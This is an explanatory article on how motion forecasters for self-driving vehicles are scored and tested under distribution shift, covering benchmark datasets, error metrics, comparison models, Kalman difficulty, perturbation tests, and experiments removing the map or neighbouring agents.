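# How well motion forecasting for self-driving vehicles holds up when roads and surrounding traffic change, and how this is tested

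## What a motion forecaster does and how its accuracy is measured

A self-driving vehicle needs to predict where other road users will be so that it can plan its own movements. This is called motion forecasting, or trajectory prediction. A forecaster is a model that takes the recent movement of everything around the vehicle, together with a map of the road, and outputs likely paths for nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians over the next few seconds. Researchers call each of these road users an agent. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that carries the sensors. The target agent is the agent whose path the forecaster must predict, and in some tests it is the ego vehicle itself. A scenario is one recorded stretch of traffic, usually about ten seconds long.

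In most designs the software runs in stages. Perception programs turn lidar, camera and radar readings into tracks, each a record of one agent's position over time. The forecaster extends those tracks into the future, and a planner then chooses a path and speed that keep the ego vehicle clear of them. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, describe forecasts as the primary input to planning, so a bad forecast can easily cause a bad manoeuvre. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the planner may brake hard for no reason, with a human driver close behind. If the forecaster predicts that the car will stay in its lane but it cuts in, the planner holds its speed until the tracks show the change, and by then the gap may have closed.

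Some systems forecast directly from images and lidar points instead of from tracks. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), calls this perception-based forecasting and uses "scenario-based" for models that start from tracks and a map. The large public benchmarks mostly test scenario-based models.

### From past tracks to six possible paths

The input to a forecast describes the agents and the road. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which represents each agent as a series of states, ten per second, with its position, size, heading and velocity. The other agents around the target and their motion make up its social context. The road is represented by an HD map, a detailed map prepared in advance, which shows lane centres and edges,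 crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps as lines and polygons with a point every half metre. The input also includes the state of the traffic lights.

Early forecasters drew the map and the tracks of moving objects as an overhead picture and ran an image-recognition network over it. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that the field moved on because these pictures took a lot of computing and lost information where one thing covered another. Newer models represent lane edges, crosswalk outlines and the tracks of moving cars as chains of points, so one kind of network can process all of them.

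In the first step, encoding, a network converts each line into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its shape and attributes. Before encoding, many models express the coordinates relative to the target agent, so that a left turn produces similar numbers wherever it happens in the city.

The next step relates the vectors to one another, usually by attention. From the vector of each element i (a lane, a car, a pedestrian) the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then forms weights and a new vector zᵢ:

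aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The weights for each element add up to one, and training determines which pairs get large weights. After several rounds, the vector of a car nearing a junction also carries information about the turning lane ahead and the pedestrian at the kerb. No weight is exactly zero, so a parked car two streets away, if it is in the input, has some influence on the forecast, though training can make it negligible.

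In the last step, decoding, the network turns the target agent's final vector into K paths, each with a probability. It produces several because the same past can lead to a left turn, a right turn or a stop. K is usually six. *MotionLM* (2023), which presents a forecaster built like a language model, reports that Waymo's prediction challenge requires six weighted trajectories per target agent. Ettinger and colleagues trained their baseline with a "min-of-K" loss, which counts only the error of the path closest to the recording. The other paths are free to cover other manoeuvres, but this loss does not penalise them for being implausible.

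Most forecasters predict each target agent's path separately, so the most likely paths for two cars can each look reasonable even if the cars would collide. Ettinger and colleagues therefore added a second task in which the model must predict the paths of two interacting agents jointly.

Six forecasters published between 2020 and 2023 appear often in the robustness literature. LaneGCN passes information along a graph of connected lane segments and uses attention to relate lanes and agents. AutoBot alternates between attention over time and attention across agents. SceneTransformer also alternates between the two, for all agents at once, and hides parts of its input so that one model can forecast with or without a given goal. MultiPath++ learns anchors, which are abstract templates for typical futures, and outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. MTR first locates likely destinations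 and then refines the movement towards each. Wayformer feeds tracks, map and signals to a deliberately simple attention encoder. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a preprint by Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), still uses four of the six as baselines, from AutoBot with 1.5 million parameters to a smaller version of MTR with 27.2 million.

### The recordings behind the benchmarks

Three datasets supply much of the evidence on how forecasters behave.

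| | Waymo Open Motion | Argoverse 2 | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | about 104,000 of 20 s | 250,000 of 11 s | 1,000 of 20 s |
| Driving time | 574 hours | 763 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Places | six US cities | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | Boston, Singapore |
| History given | 1 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Forecast horizon | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Samples per second | 10 | 10 | 2 |

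The number of examples in the Waymo data varies considerably between papers because researchers cut each 20-second recording into overlapping windows of about nine seconds. *MotionLM* reports 1.1 million examples from 103,000 recordings. The nuScenes recordings likewise yield about 41,000 forecasting examples. nuScenes is much smaller than the other two datasets, but it is the only one of the three that includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

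These datasets contain selected driving scenes, not a random sample. Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. Wilson and colleagues scored every track for "interestingness" and kept those with high scores, reasoning that most driving is uneventful and that accidents happen in the rest. An error in metres on these datasets therefore measures performance in selected, rather difficult traffic and does not translate into an error per mile driven.

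The tracks are also cleaner than those a car can produce while driving. Waymo made its tracks with an offboard system, a labelling program that runs after the drive. The program has no time pressure and can use later sensor frames to determine an agent's position at a given moment.

### Scoring a forecast

Write s(t) for the recorded position of the target agent at step t, T for the last step, and ŝₖ(t) for the k-th predicted path. The two standard distance scores, both in metres, are

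minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₖ(t) − s(t)‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖ŝₖ(T) − s(T)‖

minADE averages the error along the path, while minFDE takes only the error at the end point. Both take the minimum over k, so only the best of the K paths counts. Comparing minADE across papers needs some care because they choose the best path differently. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules for its public contest, uses the path with the smallest average error, whereas Shi and colleagues pick the path with the smallest final error and then average the error along it.

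Brier-FDE brings the probabilities back in:

Brier-FDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the path with the best end point. Wilson and colleagues sort the Argoverse 2 leaderboard by this score.

The remaining scores are shares of cases:

miss rate = share of cases in which no path ends within a set distance of s(T)

collision rate = share of cases in which ‖ŝₖ(t) − oⱼ(t)‖ < δ for some step t and some other agent j, whose recorded path is oⱼ

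off-road rate = share of cases in which ŝₖ(t) lies outside the mapped drivable area for some step t

Benchmarks and papers define misses and collisions differently. Argoverse 2 counts a forecast as a miss if its final position is more than 2 metres off. Waymo allows 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthways at eight seconds, and halves both for agents that start out slower than 1.4 metres per second, so the two benchmarks' miss rates are not comparable. For collisions, Navarro and colleagues set the threshold δ at 0.25 metres. Waymo's nearest equivalent, the overlap rate, uses only the most probable path and is based on whether the outlines of two agents intersect. Papers also differ on which of the K predicted paths they check for collisions or for leaving the road.

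Whatever the value of δ, collision rate can also count collisions that would not have happened. The other agents in a recording reacted to what the target agent actually did, so a predicted path that departs from the recorded one may run into a car whose driver would have given way if the target agent had taken that path.

The Argoverse 2 leaderboard of December 2022 shows how much better the best-of-K rule makes a forecaster look than it is. The top entry, BANet, had a minFDE of 1.36 metres with six paths and 4.61 metres when only one counted, and its miss rate rose from 0.19 to 0.60. A planner on the road has to act before it is clear which of the six paths is right. Ettinger and colleagues varied K and found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more paths, regardless of how good the probabilities were. To address this, they proposed mean average precision (mAP), which counts confident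 wrong paths as false alarms, and Waymo now ranks its contest by a variant of it. Robustness papers, though, mostly report the distance scores.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a car travels at 10 metres per second in the lane beside the ego vehicle, level with it. In the recording, the car stays in its lane for all six seconds. The forecaster outputs two paths. Path A, with probability 0.1, stays in the lane but moves slightly too fast, and its error grows evenly to 1 metre. Path B, with probability 0.9, moves 3.5 metres sideways and passes through the ego vehicle's position at five seconds. Its errors at seconds one to six are 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 metres.

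Path A has an average error of 0.58 metres and path B 1.92 metres. The benchmark therefore records a minADE of 0.58, a minFDE of 1.0 and no miss, which is a good result. But the planner brakes, because the forecast gives a crash a 90% chance. Brier-FDE, at 1.0 + 0.81 = 1.81, does penalise the misplaced confidence, but the penalty can never exceed 1, however inaccurate the favoured path is. A collision check detects the problem with path B if it examines the most probable path as well as the most accurate one.

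The collision rate also fails as a check in the reverse case, where the car does cut in but the forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to it staying in its lane and 0.1 to a nearly correct cut-in. The distance scores are again excellent. The collision rate is zero because the most probable path involves no collision, and the planner has little reason to slow down.

### Why an ordinary test set resembles the training data

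Benchmarks hold back some scenarios for testing, and how they choose them affects what the score measures. Wilson and colleagues split the Argoverse 2 scenarios at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Ettinger and colleagues assigned each Waymo recording using a hash of its date and vehicle. This keeps all of a car's recordings from one day in the same set, but the split doesn't depend on location, so the same junction can appear in both training and test scenarios.

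Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, note that the two sides of a data split still share sensors, map format, data processing, geography and the rules for selecting scenarios. When Navarro and colleagues randomly split a subset of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, average distance errors on the test part were within 1% of those on the validation part.

Dataset makers want test sets to have a distribution similar to the training data. Fong and colleagues argue that otherwise chance differences between the two distort the ranking of methods. They checked 32 methods for object detection, not forecasting, and found a correlation of 99.7% between validation and test scores on nuScenes, compared with 82.4% on KITTI, an older driving dataset. A matched test set is the right way to decide which of two models is better on familiar traffic, but it cannot show how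 either will do after a distribution shift, that is, when the scenarios a model meets differ in kind from those it trained on.

### Four ways to test under shift

Researchers have found several ways to create such a difference. The most controlled is the perturbation test, which edits recorded scenarios, for instance by deleting agents or bending the road. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the forecast comes from the edit. However, the edited scene may never occur in real traffic, and if the edit bends the road, the recorded path is no longer the correct forecast.

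Re-splitting divides existing recordings into new training and test sets according to a property such as road shape or closeness to danger. The experimenter trains the forecaster on scenarios from one part of the property's range (the seen set) and tests it on scenarios from the part held back (the unseen set). All the traffic is real and recorded by the same sensors. But scenarios with an unusual property are often harder to predict as well as unfamiliar, so a rise in error could come from either or both.

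In a transfer test, researchers train a model in one place or on one dataset and test it on another. This most closely resembles a company opening service in a new city, although many things change at once if the datasets differ too. Before moving models between Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data, Yao and colleagues had to set both to five seconds of history and a 4.1-second prediction horizon, and remove lane boundaries, which the Waymo data lack inside junctions.

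The last approach changes the quality of the input and can leave the traffic unchanged. It replaces the cleaned-up tracks and prepared map with the live output of the vehicle's own perception system, including late detections, broken tracks and misplaced lane lines. A forecaster that scores very well on offboard labels may never have trained on such errors.

Nearly all such tests are open-loop, meaning they compare predicted paths with a fixed recording. In closed-loop tests, the vehicle acts on the forecast and the scene responds. These tests are slower and need a simulator, but they can show whether a two-metre error leads to hard braking or a collision, or has no effect.

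## What a drop in accuracy under shift can mean

A forecaster's error can rise on a new set of scenarios for three reasons. The new scenarios may be harder, so any forecaster would do worse on them. They may be unfamiliar, so this forecaster does worse than one with more suitable training. Or the right answer may have changed, so the same past tracks and the same kind of map are now followed by different motion.

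A forecaster trained on ordinary crossroads can lose accuracy at a five-arm roundabout for three reasons. Cars there have more exits, so their paths are harder for any model to predict. The training data also contained few roundabouts. And if cars on this roundabout must give way to cars entering it, but the training data came from places with the opposite rule, the forecaster will predict that the wrong car gives way. More recordings of roundabouts would help with the lack of examples, but a driver's choice of exit would still be hard to predict. To handle the priority rule, the forecaster needs local recordings or an input that specifies which rule applies.

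Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, express a similar division as a formula. They tested it on census data and satellite images, but it applies to any model with a measurable error. P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. R_P(x) is the model's average error on input x when outcomes follow P, and R_Q(x) is the same when they follow Q. S is a distribution of inputs that are common in both. Then

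error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S means the average over inputs drawn from S, and likewise for P and Q. The first bracket is large if the test set contains more of the inputs that the model already found hard in training. E_S[R_Q − R_P] compares errors on the same inputs under old and new outcomes, so it measures a changed answer. The final bracket is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To find S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and give most weight to those it cannot place with confidence.

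In one example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict from demographic data whether someone has a job is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If most of the drop came from a change in how demographics relate to employment, people with the same demographics would have different chances of having a job in the two states.

The final bracket still mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity. A type of junction missing from a model's training data may be hard to forecast even after training on thousands of such junctions, so separating the two effects requires a second model.

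### Training a comparison model on the test kind of scene

Researchers commonly test a model on held-out data of the kind it was trained on, then on data of a new kind. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from fields such as medicine and wildlife monitoring, that this comparison is misleading because the new scenes may be harder as well as less familiar. One WILDS task is to find wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the crop is dense, so if the North American fields are denser, accuracy will be lower there even for a model trained only on images of those fields.

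Their solution is to keep the test scenes fixed and change the training data. Take an invented forecaster with a minFDE of 2.0 metres on seen scenarios and 3.0 metres on unseen ones. A comparison model of the same design, trained on the same number of scenarios but of the unseen kind, scores 2.7 metres on the same unseen test set. Then

total rise = 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 m

difficulty = 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7 m

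unfamiliarity = 3.0 − 2.7 = 0.3 m

The forecaster's error is 50% higher on the unseen scenarios, but only 11% higher than that of a model trained for them.

The 0.7 metres is the added difficulty only for models of this design trained on this much data, and a better design might reduce it. If the right answer has also changed, the comparison model will have learned the new answer, so the 0.3 metres includes the effect of that change.

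The comparison also requires a lot of data from the shifted conditions. If a benchmark holds back 15% of its scenarios for testing, those are too few to train a second model on equal terms. Koh and colleagues had too little such data on all ten datasets, so where they could, they trained the comparison model on a mixture of original and shifted data, keeping the total number of examples similar. On the wheat task, the mixed model reached 63.3% accuracy on the test regions and the original model 49.6%. Because the mixed model has to fit both kinds of data, it may do worse than a model trained only on data from the test regions, in which case the gap of 13.7 points understates the effect of the shift.

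They accept the usual comparison when the training and test groups are interchangeable, as when cameras in a wildlife study are randomly assigned to one group or the other. That justification does not apply to a benchmark that deliberately holds back its most crowded or dangerous scenarios for testing.

Real figures for forecasters come from Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, a software framework that converts several driving datasets to one format. They trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset in turn. The Brier-FDE scores for two of the datasets were:

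| | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Trained on Waymo | 4.04 | 3.22 |

The error of the model trained on Argoverse 2 rises by 2.17, from 2.90 to 5.07, when it is tested on Waymo data. The model trained on Waymo has an error of 3.22 on the same data, so 0.32 of the rise comes from the greater difficulty of the Waymo scenarios and 1.85 from unfamiliarity or a changed answer. The Waymo model's error rises by only 0.82 when it is tested on Argoverse 2, but this understates the effect of the shift because the Argoverse 2 scenarios are easier. Its error there is 1.14 higher than that of the model trained on Argoverse 2.

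The same experiments show why the training sets must be equally large. When each model was trained on 30,000 samples, the Waymo model scored 4.42 on nuScenes and the nuScenes model 3.38, a gap of 1.04. With the full datasets, 1.8 million samples for Waymo and 32,000 for nuScenes, the gap shrank to 0.37 because the additional data made up for much of the Waymo model's unfamiliarity with nuScenes.

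Few robustness papers on forecasting train a comparison model of this kind. Navarro and colleagues, for instance, compare a model's score under shift with the same model's score when the data are split at random. The two test sets contain different scenarios, so the result includes any difference in their difficulty. A weak forecaster may also seem stable only because it had little accuracy to lose, so the study also scores every model against a reference forecaster that receives neither the map nor the neighbours as input.

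### Kalman error as a cheap gauge of difficulty

Researchers without a comparison model can still estimate how hard the scenarios are, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter estimates an agent's position and velocity by repeatedly combining its last prediction with the newest measurement. It then extends that motion in a straight line, without using a map or other agents. Feng and colleagues define a scenario's Kalman difficulty as the distance between the filter's end point and the recorded one. A car that holds its speed on a straight road scores close to zero, while one that brakes for a turn may score 40 metres or more.

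Most benchmark traffic is fairly easy as measured by Kalman difficulty. About 46% of the trajectories in Argoverse 2 and 42% of those in nuScenes have a Kalman difficulty below 10, against 24% in the Waymo data. A model trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo therefore faces harder traffic as well as a new dataset, which is consistent with the comparison above.

The gauge is rough because it measures how far a path departs from constant motion, which is not always what makes the path hard to predict. On a sharp bend with no side roads, the filter predicts a car's path badly, but a model with a map can predict it easily. A car that passes a motorway exit at constant speed gets a low score, even though it could well have taken the exit.

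Feng and colleagues' results for MTR on nuScenes also suggest that high Kalman difficulty is easy to confuse with unfamiliarity. When they trained the model on nuScenes alone, its Brier-FDE was 4.52 on scenarios with a difficulty between 30 and 50, and 4.25 on those between 50 and 100. Training on all three datasets cut the first figure to 2.97 but left the second almost unchanged at 4.20. Much of the error in the 30 to 50 range therefore came from a lack of training examples, even though those scenarios had high Kalman difficulty. The error in the 50 to 100 range may remain because those scenarios are hard for any model, or because even the combined data contain too few of them.

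A more careful way to use Kalman difficulty is to hold it roughly constant while varying how new the scenarios are. In the preprint *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) built two test sets from Waymo data, each about 20% harder than its validation set by Kalman error. One contained new combinations of familiar situations, and the other contained situations absent from training. They averaged errors across classes of Kalman difficulty so that the many easy cases did not dominate. MTR's errors rose by 5.0% on the new combinations and by 14.7% on the absent situations. Because the added Kalman difficulty was similar, novelty is the most likely reason for the difference between the two increases. But they did not train a model on the held-back situations, so it is unclear how much of each increase came from difficulty.

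### Shortcuts that work on most of the training data

Easy traffic also affects what a forecaster learns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The obvious shortcut for a forecaster is to extend past motion into the future. Feng and colleagues counted 54% to 68% of the trajectories in the three datasets as straight. For many of these, the last two seconds of motion nearly determine the next six.

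Suppose that predicting from past motion alone gives an error of 1 metre in 95 of 100 training scenarios and 8 metres in the other five, which are turns where the map matters. A forecaster that ignores the map then has an average error of 1.35 metres. One that uses the map well enough to halve the error at the five turns averages 1.15 metres. The two differ by only 0.2 metres on a leaderboard, but by 4 metres at those turns. Training minimises the same kind of average, so it only weakly favours learning to use the map properly.

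Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, looked for signs of this inside a trained network. They plotted the vectors it computed for pedestrians in a crowded scene and found the hard cases scattered among the easy ones. One hard case, a group of people walking behind another group, lay near easy cases without such interaction, and the network wrongly predicted a similar path for it. When they added a training term that pulls scenarios of similar Kalman difficulty together, the prediction for this case improved considerably. They believe the network had relied on "shortcuts learned from the dominant easy scenarios". Their evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot and a few inspected cases, and it concerns pedestrians, not cars.

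A forecaster can also make little use of the map because other inputs carry the same information. A row of parked cars traces the edge of the road, so a model can learn where the road goes from the cars alone. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) suspect in *Causal Agents* that some forecasters do this, because deleting irrelevant agents sometimes led to predicted paths that broke the rules of the mapped road.

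Neither shortcut reduces accuracy much on a random test split, because the test data also contains the parked cars and the straight roads. Under shift, the shortcuts do reduce accuracy, and the drop shows up as unfamiliarity if the comparison model could not use the same shortcut. If both models rely on it, their errors rise together and the drop looks like difficulty.

### When a forecast should stay the same

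Perturbation tests look for shortcuts more directly. Roelofs and colleagues give the formal condition. Let X be a scenario, Y the true future of the target agent, f the true relation between them and ΔX an edit to the scenario. The edit is non-causal if

f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y

and a forecaster f̂ is invariant to such edits if, for every one of them,

f̂(X + ΔX) = f̂(X)

The plus sign stands for any change to the scene, including a deletion. If removing a parked car two streets away would not have altered the target agent's path, it should not alter the forecast either.

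Whether an edit to the input should change the forecast depends on how the edit affects the future, not on how large it is. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes robustness intuitively as consistent output when the history is slightly perturbed. But switching a traffic light from green to red changes a single entry in the input and should change the forecast completely, while deleting forty parked cars changes much of the input and often should not change the forecast at all. The requirement of consistent output also does not cover edits that bend the road ahead.

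A forecaster can be invariant to changes in a scene and still be poor. A Kalman filter applied to the target agent's track gives the same forecast when any other agent is deleted, even a pedestrian stepping into the road. A useful test therefore also includes edits that should change the forecast.

It is also hard to show that an edit is non-causal, because nobody can replay the traffic without the deleted agent. Roelofs and colleagues relied on human judgement and did not ask their labellers to trace long chains of influence. In a queue of five cars ahead of the ego vehicle, they expected labellers to mark only the nearest as relevant. But if the car at the front of the queue is braking, the nearest will soon brake too, so a forecaster that accounts for this should change its forecast when the front car is deleted.

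Even when the labels are correct, a model can fail a test for more than one reason. Removing every background agent can leave a street emptier than almost any in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues list both this unfamiliarity and reliance on irrelevant agents as possible causes of the changes they measured. Deleting only a few agents keeps the scene closer to normal traffic, which makes the result easier to interpret.

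### The objection that several futures are correct

Error scores compare a forecast with the one future that was recorded, so a forecaster that reasonably predicted only a straight path gets a large error if the driver happened to turn left. A higher error under shift may therefore reflect the choices of particular drivers rather than a fault in the forecaster.

The objection is sound for a single scenario. Allowing six predicted paths and averaging over thousands of scenarios both weaken it, but neither removes it when the unseen set has more junctions, where drivers have more options. Using a comparison model addresses most of the remaining objection, because both models are tested on the same recordings and the drivers' free choices raise both errors. In the invented example, those choices are part of the 0.7 metres attributed to difficulty, and they cannot easily explain why one model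 does 0.3 metres worse than the other on a large test set.

Perturbation tests can compare the forecasts from before and after an edit with each other instead of with the recording. Roelofs and colleagues draw both sets of six paths on a grid of half-metre squares and divide the number of squares that both sets cross by the number that either set crosses. A result of 1 means that the paths cover the same squares, and 0 means that they share none. Like minADE, the measure ignores probabilities, so it misses a sharp rise in the forecast probability that a car will cut in if the six paths stay the same.

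When they use the recording, they average each scenario's absolute change in minADE. Deletions often brought the forecast closer to the recorded path, and a plain average would have let those improvements offset the declines. Such an improvement is still a failure of invariance, because the forecast moved when nothing relevant had changed.

The objection also affects the definition of invariance itself. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb and the driver passes without slowing. Deleting the pedestrian leaves the recorded path as it was, so the edit counts as non-causal. Before the event, however, a good forecaster would have allowed some chance that the pedestrian would step out and the car would brake, and without the pedestrian that chance should fall. The condition is only fair if the edit leaves the whole range of likely futures unchanged:

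p(Y | X + ΔX) = p(Y | X)

where p(Y | X) is the probability of each future given the scene. A recording contains only one of those futures, so it cannot confirm this condition. Distant parked cars probably satisfy it, while for an agent close to the target's path a modest change in the forecast may be correct.

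## Experiments that remove the map or other road users

The simplest way to measure what the map or other road users contribute to a forecast is to remove them and see how much the error rises. For the map, the increase depends a good deal on whether researchers remove it before or after training.

### Removing the map before or after training

In a retraining study, researchers train one forecaster with the map and another without it, and compare the two. In a blanking study, they train a single forecaster with the map and withhold all or part of the map only when they test it. Let e(M, M) be the average error of a forecaster that has the map in training and in testing, e(0, 0) the error of one that never has it, and e(M, 0) the error of one that loses it after training. Then

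cost of retraining without the map = e(0, 0) − e(M, M)

cost of blanking the map = [e(0, 0) − e(M, M)] + [e(M, 0) − e(0, 0)]

The bracket that appears in both lines measures how much the map helps a forecaster of this design. The other bracket measures the extra error from removing an input that the forecaster had learned to depend on. Suppose, hypothetically, that the error is 1.0 metre for a model trained and tested with the map, 1.2 metres for one trained and tested without it, and 2.5 metres for one trained with the map but tested without it. Blanking the map adds 1.5 metres of error, but the map itself accounts for only 0.2 metres of that. The other 1.3 metres arise because the forecaster was not trained to predict without the map.

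A forecaster trained without a map can learn to infer the road from how other cars move along it, while one that always has the map gains little from learning this. A retraining study is therefore more useful to a company that wants to operate where no map exists. A blanking study suits a company that wants to know what happens when the map fails to load in a car that normally uses one. If blanking the map barely reduces accuracy, the forecaster was making little use of it, though a better forecaster might have used it more.

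*Equivariant Map and Agent Geometry for Autonomous Driving Motion Prediction* (2023) compares versions of one forecaster with and without a map. The best version with a map had 5% to 9% lower errors on all six scores, with the first score falling from 0.602 to 0.549. It also had 10.1 million parameters against 5.8 million, so the larger network may account for part of the gain. The choice of map encoder made a bigger difference than the map itself. With a convolutional encoder, the kind of network used on images, the first score was 0.812, about a third worse than with no map.

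A simple method that uses a map can also do worse than one that doesn't. Wilson and colleagues cite a result from the first Argoverse dataset, in which each method made a single forecast of where a vehicle would be. A method that looked up the most similar recorded trajectory and used the map ended 8.12 metres from the true position, compared with 7.89 metres for a method that assumed constant velocity.

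Forecasters can do fairly well without a map over short horizons. *Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists LaneGCN without its map at a minADE of 0.79 metres and a minFDE of 1.29 metres on the first Argoverse dataset, which requires three-second predictions. With one predicted path instead of six, the minFDE was 3.61 metres. Another forecaster, WIMP, had a minFDE of 1.39 metres without a map in one comparison and 1.61 metres in another, where it was trained with a negative log-likelihood loss. Differences of this size make it risky to attribute the gap between one paper's map-free result and another's map-based result to the map. The short horizon also limits how much a map can help. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, so it will not yet have reached a junction 50 metres ahead.

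The evidence on blanking concerns small gaps in the map. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested three forecasters, without retraining them, after deleting up to 10% of the map points around the path each target agent actually took. The errors of two existing forecasters, DenseTNT and PRIME, increased several times over, while the error of the paper's own forecaster rose by only 20% to 30%. All three use the map to work out where the agent might be heading, so a missing stretch of lane can remove the correct option. The paper's forecaster also considers sideways movements, taken from clusters of typical trajectories, that do not require a lane.

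This test is severe even though it removes little of the map, because the deletions fall exactly where the map is most useful. Real mapping errors could be anywhere, and many would lie on roads that the target agent never takes. Still, a forecaster that generates its candidate paths from lanes can fail badly when one short piece is missing, even if retraining it without any map would reduce its accuracy much less.

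### What map-free forecasters replace the map with

Developers have worked on map-free forecasters mainly because HD maps are expensive to make and update. Most designs called map-free still use some information about the road.

The strictest design uses only the agents' tracks. The preprint *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) identifies two kinds of uncertainty in this design. An agent's past motion may not reveal enough about what it will do, and the forecaster must infer how agents relate to one another without lane information. For example, two cars ten metres apart might be in lanes that are about to merge, or they might have a barrier between them. A lane map would usually show which is true, but the tracks may look the same until one car begins to move across.

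Other forecasters replace the map with live sensor data. *BEVTraj* (2025) arranges features from the vehicle's sensors in an overhead view, which gives the forecaster information about the drivable area and the road edges. A third approach, distillation, uses an HD map in training but not on the road. Typically, a forecaster without a map learns to imitate a teacher forecaster that has one. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding* (2024) follows this approach. *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction* (2023) combined distillation with ordinary navigation maps, which are far less detailed than HD maps, and reported results close to those of forecasters that rely on HD maps. Researchers also use "mapless" for forecasters that work from a map the car estimates as it drives, as in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory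 Prediction* (2025).

By 2026, the gap had narrowed enough that developers treated the prepared map as replaceable, though they did not claim its replacements were complete. The preprint *SIPTraj* (2026) calls sensor-derived features effective substitutes for HD maps. It also says that earlier forecasters using such features lack two things the map supplied implicitly. They extract the same scene features for every agent they forecast, and they do not model which movements are physically feasible.

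A small gap in minADE between forecasters with and without a map would not show that the map is unimportant. minADE scores only the most accurate predicted path, so one of six paths can be accurate while the other five cross the kerb. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding* also uses drivable area compliance, which measures how well predicted paths stay on the road. Similar scores for a sensor-based forecaster and a map-based one would not show that road layout is unimportant either, because both receive it in some form.

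### Measuring what each neighbour contributes

Other agents are harder to study by removal. A scene may contain dozens of them, and the contribution of one can depend on which others are present. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, dealt with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Let v(S) be the forecast error when the model receives only the inputs in the set S. With the sign arranged so that a positive value means a lower error, the contribution of input i is

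φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S ∪ {i})]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. In effect, the formula adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the improvement that comes with i.

In an invented scene, a cyclist and a car are ahead of the target agent. The forecast error is 2.0 metres with neither in the input, 1.4 metres with only the cyclist, 1.6 metres with only the car and 1.2 metres with both. Adding the cyclist reduces the error by 0.6 metres if it is added before the car and by 0.4 metres if it is added after, so its average contribution is 0.5 metres. The car's average contribution is 0.3 metres, and the two add up to the full 0.8-metre reduction.

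Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target agent inside the network. For each dataset, they averaged the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene. They also inserted agents from other scenes or moments, whose contribution should be zero. On two pedestrian-heavy datasets and nuScenes, real neighbours contributed close to zero, about the same as the inserted agents. Trajectron++, one of the models they tested, had a minADE of 0.49 metres on nuScenes with or without neighbours.

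The same models did learn to use neighbours in recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to one another. Without the other players and the ball, the minADE of Trajectron++ rose from 4.86 to 6.62 in the dataset's units. The network can therefore learn interactions, but doing so would have improved its predictions little on the driving and pedestrian benchmarks.

A Shapley value near zero does not prove that a neighbour had no influence on the driver, because the model may have failed to learn that influence. A high value does not prove influence either, because something outside the model's input may affect both agents. For example, if two cars brake for a traffic light that is not in the input, the first car's braking helps to predict the second's, although neither driver is reacting to the other.

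Forecasting models have also changed since 2021. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on five more recent models in their preprint *Super Agents and Confounders*. They classed a neighbour as helpful if it raised the probability that the model gave to the recorded path. The following figures are minADE in metres.

| Forecaster and dataset | All neighbours | No neighbours | Only helpful neighbours |
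|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |
| BeTop, Waymo, joint forecasts for two agents | 0.988 | 1.221 | 0.912 |

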